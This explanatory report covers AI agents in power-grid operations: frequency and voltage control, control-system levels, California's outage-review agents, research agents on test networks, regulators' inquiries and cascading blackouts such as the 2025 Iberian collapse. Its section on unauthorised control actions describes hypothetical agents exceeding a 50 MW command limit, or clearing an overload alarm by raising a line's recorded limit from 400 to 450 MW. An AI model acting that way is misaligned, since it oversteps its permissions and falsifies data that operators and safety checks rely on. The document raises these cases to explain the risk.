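# Agentic AI in power grids and critical infrastructure: unauthorised control actions, grid instability and cascading outages

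## How is a power grid kept stable, and what is an AI agent in this setting?

A power grid is the network of power stations, lines, transformers and control systems that carries electricity from producers to users. Control-room staff run it through operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Much of this technology has acted without human help for decades. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. Utilities are starting to use agents for work such as outage planning and equipment monitoring. An agent with access to OT could send a wrong command or change a setting without permission. Whether this causes a blackout depends mostly on the existing controls and how fast each of them works.

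### Balance, frequency and voltage

Wires store almost no energy, so generators must continuously supply what customers draw plus what the lines lose as heat. The grid's frequency is the number of full cycles its alternating current completes each second, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Conventional generators all turn in step with this frequency. When customers draw more than the power stations feed in, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, likens each interconnected grid to a single large machine whose speed is the frequency.

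Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through equipment. Unlike frequency, which is practically the same everywhere on an interconnected grid, voltage differs from place to place, and it can collapse in one town even when the grid's total generation matches demand. Operators therefore have to correct it locally, by adjusting nearby generators, transformers and other devices. Much of this correction involves reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in lines and motors but does no net work.

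### The first seconds after a loss

Suppose a large power station fails. For the first moments the only thing covering the gap is inertia, the energy stored in the heavy rotating parts of the remaining generators. It slows the fall in frequency and gives other controls time to act. Engineers estimate the initial rate of fall with a short formula:

rate of change of frequency = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

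Here f0 is the normal frequency in hertz and ΔP is the lost power. S is the combined rating of the generators still connected, in gigavolt-amperes (GVA, roughly the same as gigawatts here). H is their inertia constant, the number of seconds they could deliver full rated power from their rotation alone. H × S is therefore the stored energy. The 2 appears because rotational energy is proportional to the square of speed, so losing 2% of the energy reduces the speed by only about 1%. On a 50 Hz grid that loses 1 GW, with H = 4 seconds and S = 30 GVA, the frequency starts to fall at about 0.21 Hz per second. If nothing else responded and the rate held, it would pass 49 Hz in just under five seconds.

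*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) works through a similar case at 60 Hz, in which one of thirty identical 1,000 MW generators fails. The frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second and in about two seconds reaches 59.5 Hz, the level at which much of the United States starts cutting off customers automatically. With some allowance for motors drawing less power as they slow, the frequency takes about one second to reach that level after a 2,000 MW loss on the same grid, and more than six seconds after a 500 MW loss.

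The margin also changes with the season and the weather. The Nordic Analysis Group's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025) puts the stored energy of the Nordic grid between 127 and 270 gigawatt-seconds from 2022 to 2024. The largest single loss that the Nordic operators plan for is the 1,450 MW Oskarshamn 3 nuclear unit. After subtracting the roughly 15 gigawatt-seconds that could disappear along with a lost unit, the formula gives a fall in frequency of about 0.14 Hz per second at the high end of the range and 0.32 at the low end. Frequency can therefore fall more than twice as fast after the same fault when stored energy is low, which is one reason those operators have estimated inertia in real time in their control systems since 2015.

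Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and do not supply inertia the way conventional generators do. Denholm and colleagues argue that this is less alarming than it sounds, because the same electronics can detect a fall in frequency and respond many times faster than a steam valve. A grid that responds faster needs less inertia, but it depends more on software and settings.

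### From milliseconds to hours

Protection relays are the fastest controls. A relay disconnects equipment automatically when measurements cross set limits, and it has to work in milliseconds when there is a short circuit. Under-frequency relays monitor the grid's frequency and, as a last resort, disconnect blocks of customers when it falls too far, to keep power on for the rest.

Within seconds, governors on the generators respond. Like a car's cruise control, a governor senses that the machine has slowed and lets in more steam or water. Governors stop the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to normal. That takes another layer of control, usually automatic generation control (AGC), which acts on a timescale NERC puts at one to ten minutes. AGC is a program inside the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that estimates the grid's condition and tests what would happen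 if something failed. AGC gets its measurements through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which polls remote equipment for readings, typically every two to six seconds, and sends commands to it. AGC then sends generators new setpoints, which are target values for a controller, such as a generator's output.

The arithmetic inside AGC is simple, but a person or machine that reasoned only from the frequency could send a command in the wrong direction. In one of NERC's examples, an area has bought 300 MW from its neighbours but is taking 310 MW, while the frequency is slightly high at 60.01 Hz. The area is 10 MW short on its schedule, and its duty to help lower the frequency offsets 5 MW of that. It should therefore generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is already too high.

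Dispatchers, the people in the control room, work on a scale of minutes to hours. They bring reserves online, reschedule power stations and prepare for the next failure. NERC's *Operating Reserve Management* defines the recovery period after a large loss as 15 minutes, after which operators have up to 90 more minutes to restore the reserve they used.

An agent that has to read documents, call a simulation and compose an answer operates on this last timescale. It is far too slow to replace a governor or a relay, but it can still affect them because both act on settings that a person or software entered earlier.

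### N-1 security

Operators arrange the grid in advance so that it can lose any one major component and stay within its limits, a condition known as N-1 security. In European law, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (European Commission, 2017) requires that after a contingency, the elements still in operation can accommodate the new situation without violating operational security limits. In practice, operators check this by running a computer simulation of each failure on a contingency list. A grid is in an "alert state" if it is within all its limits now, but some listed failure would take it out of the normal state even with the available countermeasures. It is in an "emergency state" once it breaches a limit.

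Software that acts on a grid can therefore do harm even when every reading stays normal, because a command can use up the margin needed for the next failure (a later section covers what happens then). The contingency check is also only as reliable as its inputs, which are the contingency list, the network model (a computer model of the grid used to predict the effect of an action) and the state estimation (the calculation of present conditions from incomplete and noisy measurements).

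The margin can also depend on automation. Losing the Olkiluoto 3 reactor in Finland would remove 1,600 MW of generation, more than losing Oskarshamn 3. To reduce the effect, a special scheme disconnects 300 MW of demand whenever Olkiluoto 3 trips. If the scheme works, the grid has to absorb 1,300 MW.

### One command, from the control room to a breaker

Engineers commonly describe control systems using the Purdue model, which has levels numbered 0 to 5, with physical equipment at the bottom and the internet at the top. Martin, Chanoski and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Architectures as a Means of Influencing Electric Energy Operational Technology*, trace the model to the 1990s, when its purpose was to separate factory control networks from office networks. The model assumes machinery is in one place, but a grid's equipment is spread out, so a US task force, the SEI ETF, adapted the levels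 in its *Reference Architecture for Electric Energy OT and Accompanying Profiles* (2022). The table shows the adapted levels alongside the AI uses that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, list for each level in joint guidance with several partner agencies.

| Level | Grid equipment (SEI ETF) | Example AI uses (CISA and ASD's ACSC) |
|---|---|---|
| 5: internet and cloud | Public cloud and web servers | Agents and language models for business processes; analysis of exported OT data |
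| 4: business | Office computers, business servers | As for level 5 |
| 3: control centre | SCADA and application servers, operator workstations | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 2: facility | Substation gateway or remote terminal unit | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 1: subsystem | Protection relays, bay controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection |
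| 0: process | Breaker connections, sensors | Source of data |

Before a dispatcher opens a circuit breaker, the switch that disconnects a line, the EMS at level 3 simulates the grid with the line out. If the result looks acceptable, the dispatcher selects the breaker on a SCADA screen and confirms the command. A front-end processor in the control centre sends the command to a gateway or remote terminal unit at level 2 in the substation. This device passes it to the line's bay controller at level 1, which energises the breaker's opening mechanism at level 0. The breaker's new position is then sent back along the same path to the screen. An AGC setpoint reaches a generator by much the same route, but without a dispatcher confirming it.

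The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC numbers the levels differently, with SCADA at level 2 and remote terminal units at level 1. A company rule of "no AI below level 3" would therefore keep an agent off the SCADA servers under this scheme but allow it onto them under the other. Cloud-based control systems fit neither scheme well, and Martin and colleagues list them as a gap that needs an adapted or new architecture.

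### Four things that people call AI

Energy companies have used some form of AI for decades, as Kroposki notes in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). The term "AI" now covers systems that fail in very different ways.

Fixed automation, such as relays and AGC, follows rules that an engineer wrote. The same inputs give the same output, and an engineer can check the rules before anyone relies on them, though the rules may still be wrong. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC counts some rule-based industrial control as a kind of AI.

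Forecasting models learn from past data to predict demand, wind output or equipment failure. Their output is a number or a warning, which does damage only through how a person or another program uses it. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, covers forecasting along with decision support that gives operators recommendations in real time.

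A reinforcement learning controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions earn a high score. PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists one called HADREC for real-time emergency control. These controllers normally choose from a set of actions that their designers fixed, and they may choose badly in situations that the simulator never produced.

Agents built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, have a much less fixed set of actions. They take a goal in ordinary language, break it into steps and choose among whatever tools they have. Ghosh and Mittal (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering*, describe developers linking LLMs to power-flow solvers, contingency analysis and protection studies through a common connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. Ghosh and Mittal reserve "agentic AI" for systems that plan and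 coordinate many steps, and give a thermostat controller as an example of the simpler "AI agent". Other sources use these terms more loosely; here "AI agent" means an LLM-based agent unless the text says otherwise. Developers usually build some randomness into LLM outputs, so the same request on the same grid may produce different plans.

### Advice, control and an overloaded line

How much an AI system may do depends on how it is deployed, not on what kind of software it is. In advisory use, the AI recommends and a person acts. In closed-loop use, the system's output controls equipment without a person approving each action. Grids have long used both arrangements. Automatic generation control (AGC) is closed-loop, while under the European regulation, regional coordinators issue recommendations. Each transmission operator may follow or reject these and remains responsible either way. CISA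 and ASD's ACSC advise limiting AI's active control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

In an invented example, a transmission line with a limit of 400 MW is carrying 440 MW, and a dispatcher asks an agent to relieve it. The agent reads the alarm, the SCADA measurements, the line's limit, the list of equipment out for maintenance and the company's operating procedures. It then tests some options with a power-flow solver, a program that calculates how much power each line will carry. Lowering one power station's output by 100 MW and raising another's by the same amount would bring the line down to 390 MW. Opening a breaker elsewhere would bring it down to 350 MW at no fuel cost. However, contingency analysis shows that after this switching, the loss of one transformer would overload a different line.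 The cheaper option would therefore meet the dispatcher's request but leave the grid without N-1 security.

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose that for such tasks the LLM should plan and explain, trusted solvers should do all the arithmetic, and a separate verification step should block any result that breaks a physical or operating limit. They propose this because an LLM writes correct and invented numbers with equal fluency, so a reader cannot tell them apart by looking. Their own contingency agent, built this way, repaired 17 of 39 test cases and cut the total number of limit violations by 52.3%. That makes the agent useful as a source of suggestions, but it is a weak basis for letting it act alone. A working verification step should at least ensure that when the agent fails, it returns "no answer found" rather than a bad command.

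The agent might only be allowed to write a recommendation. It might also be allowed to enter the new setpoints in the EMS as a draft for the dispatcher to release, which is still advisory use. If it could send changes of up to 50 MW by itself but had to ask about anything larger, it would be in closed-loop use within a narrow band. If it had the dispatcher's own SCADA rights, it could also operate breakers.

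An unauthorised control action is a command or change of settings that goes beyond what an agent has permission or instructions to do. An agent with the 50 MW permission would take such an action if it sent the 100 MW change. It would also do so if it cleared the alarm by raising the line's recorded limit in the EMS from 400 to 450 MW. Raising the limit would not move any breaker or change any generator's output, but the next contingency analysis would run with the wrong limit.

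## What do AI agents do in grid operations today?

AI agents in grid operations mostly search, check and summarise. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses a group of them to review requests to take equipment out of service, but its staff still make the decisions. Conventional automation and optimisation programs do control generators and batteries without anyone approving each command, but they are not LLM-based agents. The table sorts some American examples by how much authority the software has.

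| Authority | Example | Kind of software | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Finding operating procedures at CAISO | LLM agent | In production |
| Preparing studies | Nightly report on the next day's outages at CAISO | LLM agents | In production |
| Preparing studies | Forecasts of battery charge in Texas | Machine learning | In production |
| Recommending actions | Flagging doubtful outage requests at CAISO | LLM agents | In production |
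| Recommending actions | Advice during storms and wildfires | Machine learning combined with physics | On trial in a test control centre |
| Recommending actions | Repairs for overloads on test networks | LLM agents | Research |
| Acting in closed loop | Dispatch of power stations and batteries | Fixed automation and optimisation | In production |

### Outage review in California

To a grid operator, an "outage" usually means that a piece of equipment is out of service, often for planned maintenance, rather than a blackout. The equipment's owner has to ask the operator first, because removing a line or a power station can leave the grid without N-1 security. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of its project, explains that the details in each request feed into market and reliability studies. CAISO's staff verify every entry,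 because if a request named the wrong line, those studies would assume the wrong line was out of service.

CAISO is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, so it watches over grid security in other operators' areas as well as its own. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that in this role it handles more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, with roughly 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours of combined work for each outage day. Khuhro is an executive at Open Access Technology International (OATI), which built the agents with CAISO.

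Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the system, Genie, in July 2025, when CAISO's operators were testing four agents one at a time. One agent reads a request and any attached free-text notes, interprets them with CAISO's own dictionary of operating terms, and flags discrepancies. Similarity-search agents compare the request with past outages that involved the same equipment, location or procedure. Report-writing agents then combine the results into summaries for the transmission, generation and reliability departments. OATI split the work this way partly so that testers could check each task separately and catch invented answers.

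The version now in production has a Workflow Agent that writes the nightly reports and an Advisor Agent that answers questions about procedures and past outages, with citations. A Recon Agent monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change. Khuhro also lists "autonomous agents" that combine analysis, monitoring and advice. An event or a coordinating program triggers them, but reviewers keep final authority over the outcome.

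Each night Genie analyses more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes. It checks how each outage appears in the network model, estimates its effect on the market, compares it with earlier cases and looks for keywords. Analysts have the results when they start work. Looking up a procedure or a circuit diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes.

The eight minutes are computing time, and people still have to read the results and decide, so 40 hours of work has not shrunk to eight minutes. Khuhro gives no figures for the analyst hours saved or for how often Genie misses a faulty request or raises a false alarm. The miss rate matters more for reliability. Khuhro's article summarises a panel at a 2026 engineering conference, where someone asked how to test for missed events. The panel sensibly recommended comparing the AI with classical methods, validating each use separately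 and keeping a person in the loop.

The production figures also reached the public through the vendor, OATI, which published them after Gopinathan, a senior adviser at CAISO, presented them to the panel. CAISO's own account covers only the prototype. In it, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote that the AI's suggestions would remain advisory. In both accounts a person makes the decisions, so that claim is better supported than the claim about speed. Genie could still mislead a reviewer, but a person has to accept the mistake before it affects the grid.

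### Forecasts in use and advice on trial

Control rooms used machine learning before they used agents. ERCOT uses it to forecast how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasts update hourly and cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. They average the results of seven kinds of model, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. As of August 2025, ERCOT listed LLM support for operators only as a potential use. Its examples included recommending when to disconnect customers in an emergency, which would be much more consequential than finding a procedure.

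Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, have been working on how agents get their data. Alex Anderson of PNNL told the conference panel that LLMs invent categories of grid data that do not exist and sometimes ignore instructions, such as by writing a query in the wrong language. PNNL's design gives agents an established vocabulary for grid data, the Common Information Model, and has them call ordinary power-flow solvers. An agent would look for overloads and voltage problems, find a way to shift power, and rerun the contingency analysis with its proposed action included. Anderson's warning about stale data applies even if the agent follows every step correctly, because the solver's results would describe the grid as it was when the data were collected.

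PNNL is also testing decision support with Amazon Web Services in its test control centre, according to the science news site AZoM. The scenarios include choosing which lines to shut off during wildfires and keeping power flowing in a hurricane. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of how a grid behaves, an approach known as neuro-symbolic AI. Todd Hay, a PNNL engineer, argues that operators need this help because data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds. An LLM agent is also too slow to react in that time, though it could sort information for the operator afterwards.

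The work with Amazon supports the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for AI in science. The programme also funds AI for interconnection studies, as Larson notes in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). These studies test whether the grid can safely take on a new power station or large customer. An error could be serious, but engineers have much longer to find it than a dispatcher has during an emergency.

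The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, is developing and demonstrating control-room tools with utilities through an initiative called OpenPowerAI. Some of the initiative's applications keep operational data separate from the model, or run a downloadable model on a utility's own computers. EPRI's plan for future control rooms also covers switching and dispatch, but keeps a human in the loop and preserves manual control. Khuhro groups CAISO, PNNL and EPRI as three deployments "moving from pilot to production". Of the three, only CAISO's is described as being in daily use in live operations.

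### Software that already acts on its own

Large batteries already follow commands that no person individually approves. In Texas, a program called security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) runs about every five minutes. It finds the cheapest combination of output that keeps power lines within their limits, then sends each power station and large battery a target. Faster automatic signals adjust output between runs. SCED is a mathematical optimiser, so engineers can reproduce a result that looks wrong.

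Distributed energy resources (DERs) are small generators, batteries and controllable loads connected to local networks. Utilities and private companies often control many of them at once through a distributed energy resource management system (DERMS). Schedules, prices and optimisation programs usually determine the instructions it sends. This is also closed-loop use, although it does not require an LLM.

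The two kinds of software may not stay separate. The American Public Power Association describes Genie as a layer of intelligence for OATI's existing and future products, including its DERMS. It does not describe Genie as able to send commands, and a chatbot that explained what the batteries were doing would still be advisory. But once both programs run on the same platform, it is a fairly small technical step from explaining an instruction to issuing one.

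An agent without control rights could also change what power stations and batteries do if it had permission to edit the data going into ERCOT's security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED). ERCOT found that errors in this data caused most pricing anomalies in its real-time market. Its rule-based checks were slow and error-prone, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT was developing a machine-learning tool to find such problems sooner.

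### How research agents perform on test networks

Most published tests of grid agents use small public networks in a simulator. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) tested an early prototype of the same name from Argonne National Laboratory, using six LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested it mainly on the IEEE 118-bus case, a simplified model of part of the grid in the American Midwest in 1962. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. One task was optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest combination of generator outputs that keeps the network within its limits. All six models succeeded at this task every time.

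An ordinary solver did the calculation behind that 100%. The LLM only had to understand the request, call the right tool with the right inputs and explain the answer. The result shows that LLMs can operate a solver, which is useful because an engineer could get a study without writing code, but it doesn't show that they can run a grid.

The second task required more judgement. GridMind simulated the loss of each line in turn, and the LLM had to pick the five most critical lines. Five of the models chose the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini chose one different line and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer, so they could not say which result was right. They suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the others missed. If so, an operator who relied on the majority answer would have underestimated the worst overload.

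An example run in the same paper shows another kind of error. The solver reported that it had converged on a solution for the 118-bus network, and GridMind's checking step scored the solution 7.2 out of 10. But demand was 4,242 MW and generation only 3,868.4 MW, a gap of 373.6 MW, or almost 9% of demand. No real grid could run like that. GridMind's design calls for a check that supply and demand match to within a tiny fraction of a megawatt, yet the result still reached the user. The agent warned that the two totals might come from different versions of the demand data and suggested checking them. The warning was useful, but an automatic control program that read only the word "converged" would have missed it.

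Stronger models have since replaced these 2025 models and may not make some of the same mistakes. The mismatch in the power balance probably comes more from the software around the LLM, so a better model alone would not fix it.

Rojas and colleagues report that EVAgent, which schedules electric-car charging by calling an optimisation program, matched the program's best schedule. An LLM working alone left between 7.5 and 9.5 times as much of the drivers' energy demand unmet. They also report on GridDebugAgent, the contingency agent, which had a harder task and repaired 17 of 39 cases. A plausible explanation is that an agent does well when a solver can compute the whole answer, and much worse when it has to work out for itself what to change.

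Grid-Agent, another research system, also tries to repair violations of operating limits. One agent plans the repair and a second tests it in an isolated simulation before the system accepts it. Its results are hard to compare with GridMind's or GridDebugAgent's because the field has no shared way to evaluate such agents, as Rojas and colleagues point out. They propose measuring usefulness, correctness, safe failure and cost separately.

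### What a simulated test leaves out

A test network comes with complete data, and the simulator treats that data as correct. Real operators depend on state estimation, whose inputs may be late, missing or wrong. ERCOT describes much of its accumulated data as incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and difficult to access. An agent that scores well on a clean test case could therefore do much worse in a control room, even if its reasoning were just as good.

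GridMind was also tested on smaller networks, with at most 300 buses, while the model of a regional grid has thousands. A solver can handle the larger model, but the agent has to pick out what matters from far more results. The standard test cases have appeared in published research for decades, so an LLM may have seen their solutions during training, but it could not have seen future outages in California.

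Power-flow calculations show the grid only after it has settled, not how frequency and voltage move in the seconds after a switch opens or whether a relay disconnects something in the meantime. An action can therefore be dangerous to carry out even if the settled grid looks safe. Engineers use dynamic simulations to check for this, but GridMind's tests did not include them.

A high score on these tests does not show whether an agent with permission to control live equipment would stay within its permissions. GridMind's tools could solve a case, change a customer's demand in the model and simulate the loss of a line. None of them could open a real breaker, and the user could undo a bad attempt by reloading the case. A trial that ran an agent alongside live operations, with its commands disconnected, would expose it to real data and time pressure, but could not show how the grid would have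 responded to its commands.

### What regulators know about utilities' use of AI

CAISO and ERCOT have published how they use AI, but many utilities have not, and some regulators have begun to ask. On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered the state's gas, water and electric utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI. They had 60 days, until mid-November, to file their first reports. The headline of Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026) calls this an audit, but it began as a request for information, so the commission had no findings to announce.

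*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that utilities' growing uses of AI include inspections, outage modelling and customer service. State officials want each utility to report how it uses AI and what type it uses, such as machine learning or generative AI. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service said that a possible failure or misconfiguration, meaning a wrong setting or permission, "represents a new risk category" for the commission. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further regulation it needs. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory of its AI uses.

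Connecticut may ask for more detail. In October 2026 its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review. Tong said that utilities there were certainly using AI but that the extent was not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The petition covers metering, power-station maintenance technology and outside vendors, and it asks how much human oversight each system has. The answers about oversight would be the most useful for judging the risk to the grid, because "outage modelling" could describe anything from a weekly forecast to a program that switches lines by itself.

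## How does a local fault become a blackout and reach other services?

A local fault becomes a blackout through a cascading outage, in which each piece of equipment that disconnects makes another more likely to disconnect. The outage can spread through overloaded lines, voltage outside its safe range, or a mismatch between generation and demand, and large blackouts usually involve more than one of these. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the final collapse took less than 90 seconds. Investigators did not find AI among the causes, but a collapse started by an agent's command would follow the same physics.

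### Overloads that move from line to line

When a line disconnects, its power shifts at once to every other path between the same generators and customers, in amounts that depend on each path's electrical properties. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* that grid failures therefore spread differently from a disease, which passes between neighbours. The next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away, as happened repeatedly in the 1996 blackout in the western United States.

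An overloaded line heats up, expands and sags. If it touches a tree, or if the heavy current triggers a relay meant to detect faults, the line disconnects and its power also shifts to other lines. The early steps often take minutes, so dispatchers may have time to reduce the flow. Later steps tend to come faster because fewer lines are left to carry the power.

Suppose three identical parallel lines supply a city. Each has a limit of 100 MW, and together they carry 190 MW, or about 63 MW each. If one fails, the other two carry 95 MW each, still within their limits. Now suppose an agent opens one line for maintenance. The other two carry 95 MW each, so neither exceeds its limit and no alarm sounds. But if another line fails, the last one has to carry all 190 MW, almost twice its limit. Unless someone cuts the flow quickly, that line disconnects too and the city loses its supply.

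Together, the three lines can carry at most 200 MW with N-1 security, because any two of them must be able to take the whole flow. With one line out, the secure maximum drops to 100 MW. Dispatchers would therefore have to reduce the flow by 90 MW before the agent opened the line, perhaps by running a power station inside the city. Contingency analysis would show that this reduction was needed, but current readings would not.

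### Voltage that leaves its range

Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power, and their consumption grows with the square of the current. When voltage falls, many motors draw more current to do the same work. The lines then consume more reactive power, which lowers the voltage further. Nearby generators can support the voltage by supplying more reactive power, but only until they reach their limits. After that, voltage can collapse across a region.

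Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce more reactive power than they consume, which raises the voltage unless something absorbs the surplus. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect for this purpose. Too much voltage damages insulation and electronics, so relays disconnect generators when the voltage passes a set level. But disconnecting a generator that was absorbing reactive power raises the voltage at neighbouring plants, and their relays may disconnect them as well.

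*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calls this an overvoltage cascade and notes that most research on cascades has focused on overloaded lines. An agent needs to distinguish the two because their warning signs are nearly opposite. Reducing the flow on a line usually relieves an overload, but it can worsen an overvoltage.

### Loss of frequency balance

If under-frequency relays disconnect too few customers after a loss of generation, the frequency keeps falling until power stations disconnect to protect their turbines. This deepens the shortage and makes the frequency fall faster. In Britain in August 2019, customer disconnections stopped a fall in frequency before it reached that stage, though more than a million customers lost power.

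A cascade can also split a grid into electrical islands, each of which has to balance supply and demand with its own generators and customers. Even if the grid had enough generation in total, one island can end up with too little and another with too much. In an island with too little, frequency falls and some customers have to be disconnected. In one with too much, frequency rises and over-frequency relays start disconnecting power stations.

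Sometimes a grid splits because generators in one region lose synchronism with the rest, meaning they no longer turn in step. Large currents then surge back and forth between the regions, and relays disconnect the lines between them. This usually protects the healthier side, but the weaker side loses support from its neighbours when it most needs it.

### How relays can widen an outage

A relay disconnects a piece of equipment when measurements, usually taken nearby, indicate that it is unsafe. The relay does not check whether the rest of the grid can manage without that equipment. A distance relay, for example, divides voltage by current to estimate how far away a short circuit is. A short circuit produces low voltage and high current, but so does a very heavy load on a weakened grid. The relay can therefore disconnect a healthy line just when the grid needs it, as happened in the 2003 North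 American blackout.

Making relays less sensitive is also risky, because a short circuit that stays connected can destroy a transformer that takes months or years to replace. Engineers therefore try to set each relay to disconnect faulty equipment quickly but tolerate brief disturbances. An agent that changed such a setting might cause no visible trouble until a disturbance occurred, possibly months later.

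### How far does a cascade spread?

The branching model treats failures like a family tree. Each failure causes, on average, λ (lambda) failures in the next generation. One initial failure therefore leads to an average of λ failures in the next generation, λ² in the one after, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.5, the expected total is 2 failures, including the first. At λ = 0.9 it is 10. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. A small loss of margin therefore matters much more on a grid that is already under stress. At λ = 1 or above, the sum has no finite value, and a cascade could continue until no equipment was left to fail.

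Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts of random events, about 41% of cascades at λ = 0.9 stop after the first failure. The average still reaches 10 because a few cascades grow very large.

*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) measured λ from 14 years of line outages at a large North American utility. An outage counted as the start of a new cascade if it came an hour or more after the previous one, and as the start of a new generation within the same cascade if the gap was shorter than that but longer than a minute. The 10,942 automatic outages formed 6,687 cascades, with λ = 0.28. About 84% of the cascades ended with the first generation, and only 0.7% reached ten or more outages.

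A Poisson model with λ = 0.28 predicts that at most 76% of cascades stop that early. Real cascades on this grid stopped early more often, but the average is the same, so the ones that continued must have been larger than in the model. The share of cascades that stop early is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

In cascades that involved bad weather, λ was 0.55, compared with 0.13 in the others, which would give expected totals of about 2.2 and 1.15 failures. Some of this gap is probably an artefact, because a storm can knock down two unrelated lines within an hour, and the method would count the second failure as a consequence of the first. Dobson and colleagues raise this problem too.

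*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) contrasts the branching model, which leaves out power flows, the layout of the network and the operators' response, with simulations that include them. In its simplest form, the model also gives every failure the same λ. In the three-line example, the first failure normally causes no others, but with one line out for maintenance it almost certainly causes another. That maintenance outage would barely change a 14-year average. The model is useful for comparing periods or grids, but an agent cannot use it to judge whether a particular switching action is safe.

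### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people lost power when the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, mostly related to voltage control. The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says* reports that Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said nothing in the earlier findings pointed to a cyberattack.

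The day began as an ordinary sunny spring day, with Spain exporting about 5 GW. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, describes two episodes in which power and frequency swung back and forth, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France responded by cutting exports and switching more lines into service. They also set a high-voltage direct current (HVDC) link to France to carry a constant amount of power.

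These measures stopped the swings, but they also raised the voltage. Lower exports reduced the load on the lines, and the extra lines produced reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises |
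| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The HVDC link to France stops, and the collapse is complete |

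The first 500 MW was lost because plants reduced their output, not because of a fault. Spanish rules required these plants to operate at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to output. As they generated less, they also absorbed less reactive power, regardless of the local voltage. Albustami and Taha estimate that at a typical power factor of 0.98, this reduced absorption by about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons, according to Power Magazine.

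The Granada transformer connected plants that were absorbing another 165 MVAr of reactive power. Its overvoltage protection disconnected it even though the transmission side was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV), within the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. ENTSO-E's panel found that some plants had relays set below the required levels, and that voltage could be higher inside a plant's network than on the transmission grid. Either problem could explain why a transformer disconnected while the transmission voltage was still within the limit.

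Each later disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage further. Spain had little margin for this rise because it allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants could therefore start to disconnect at a voltage that operators were allowed to accept.

### Could anything have stopped it?

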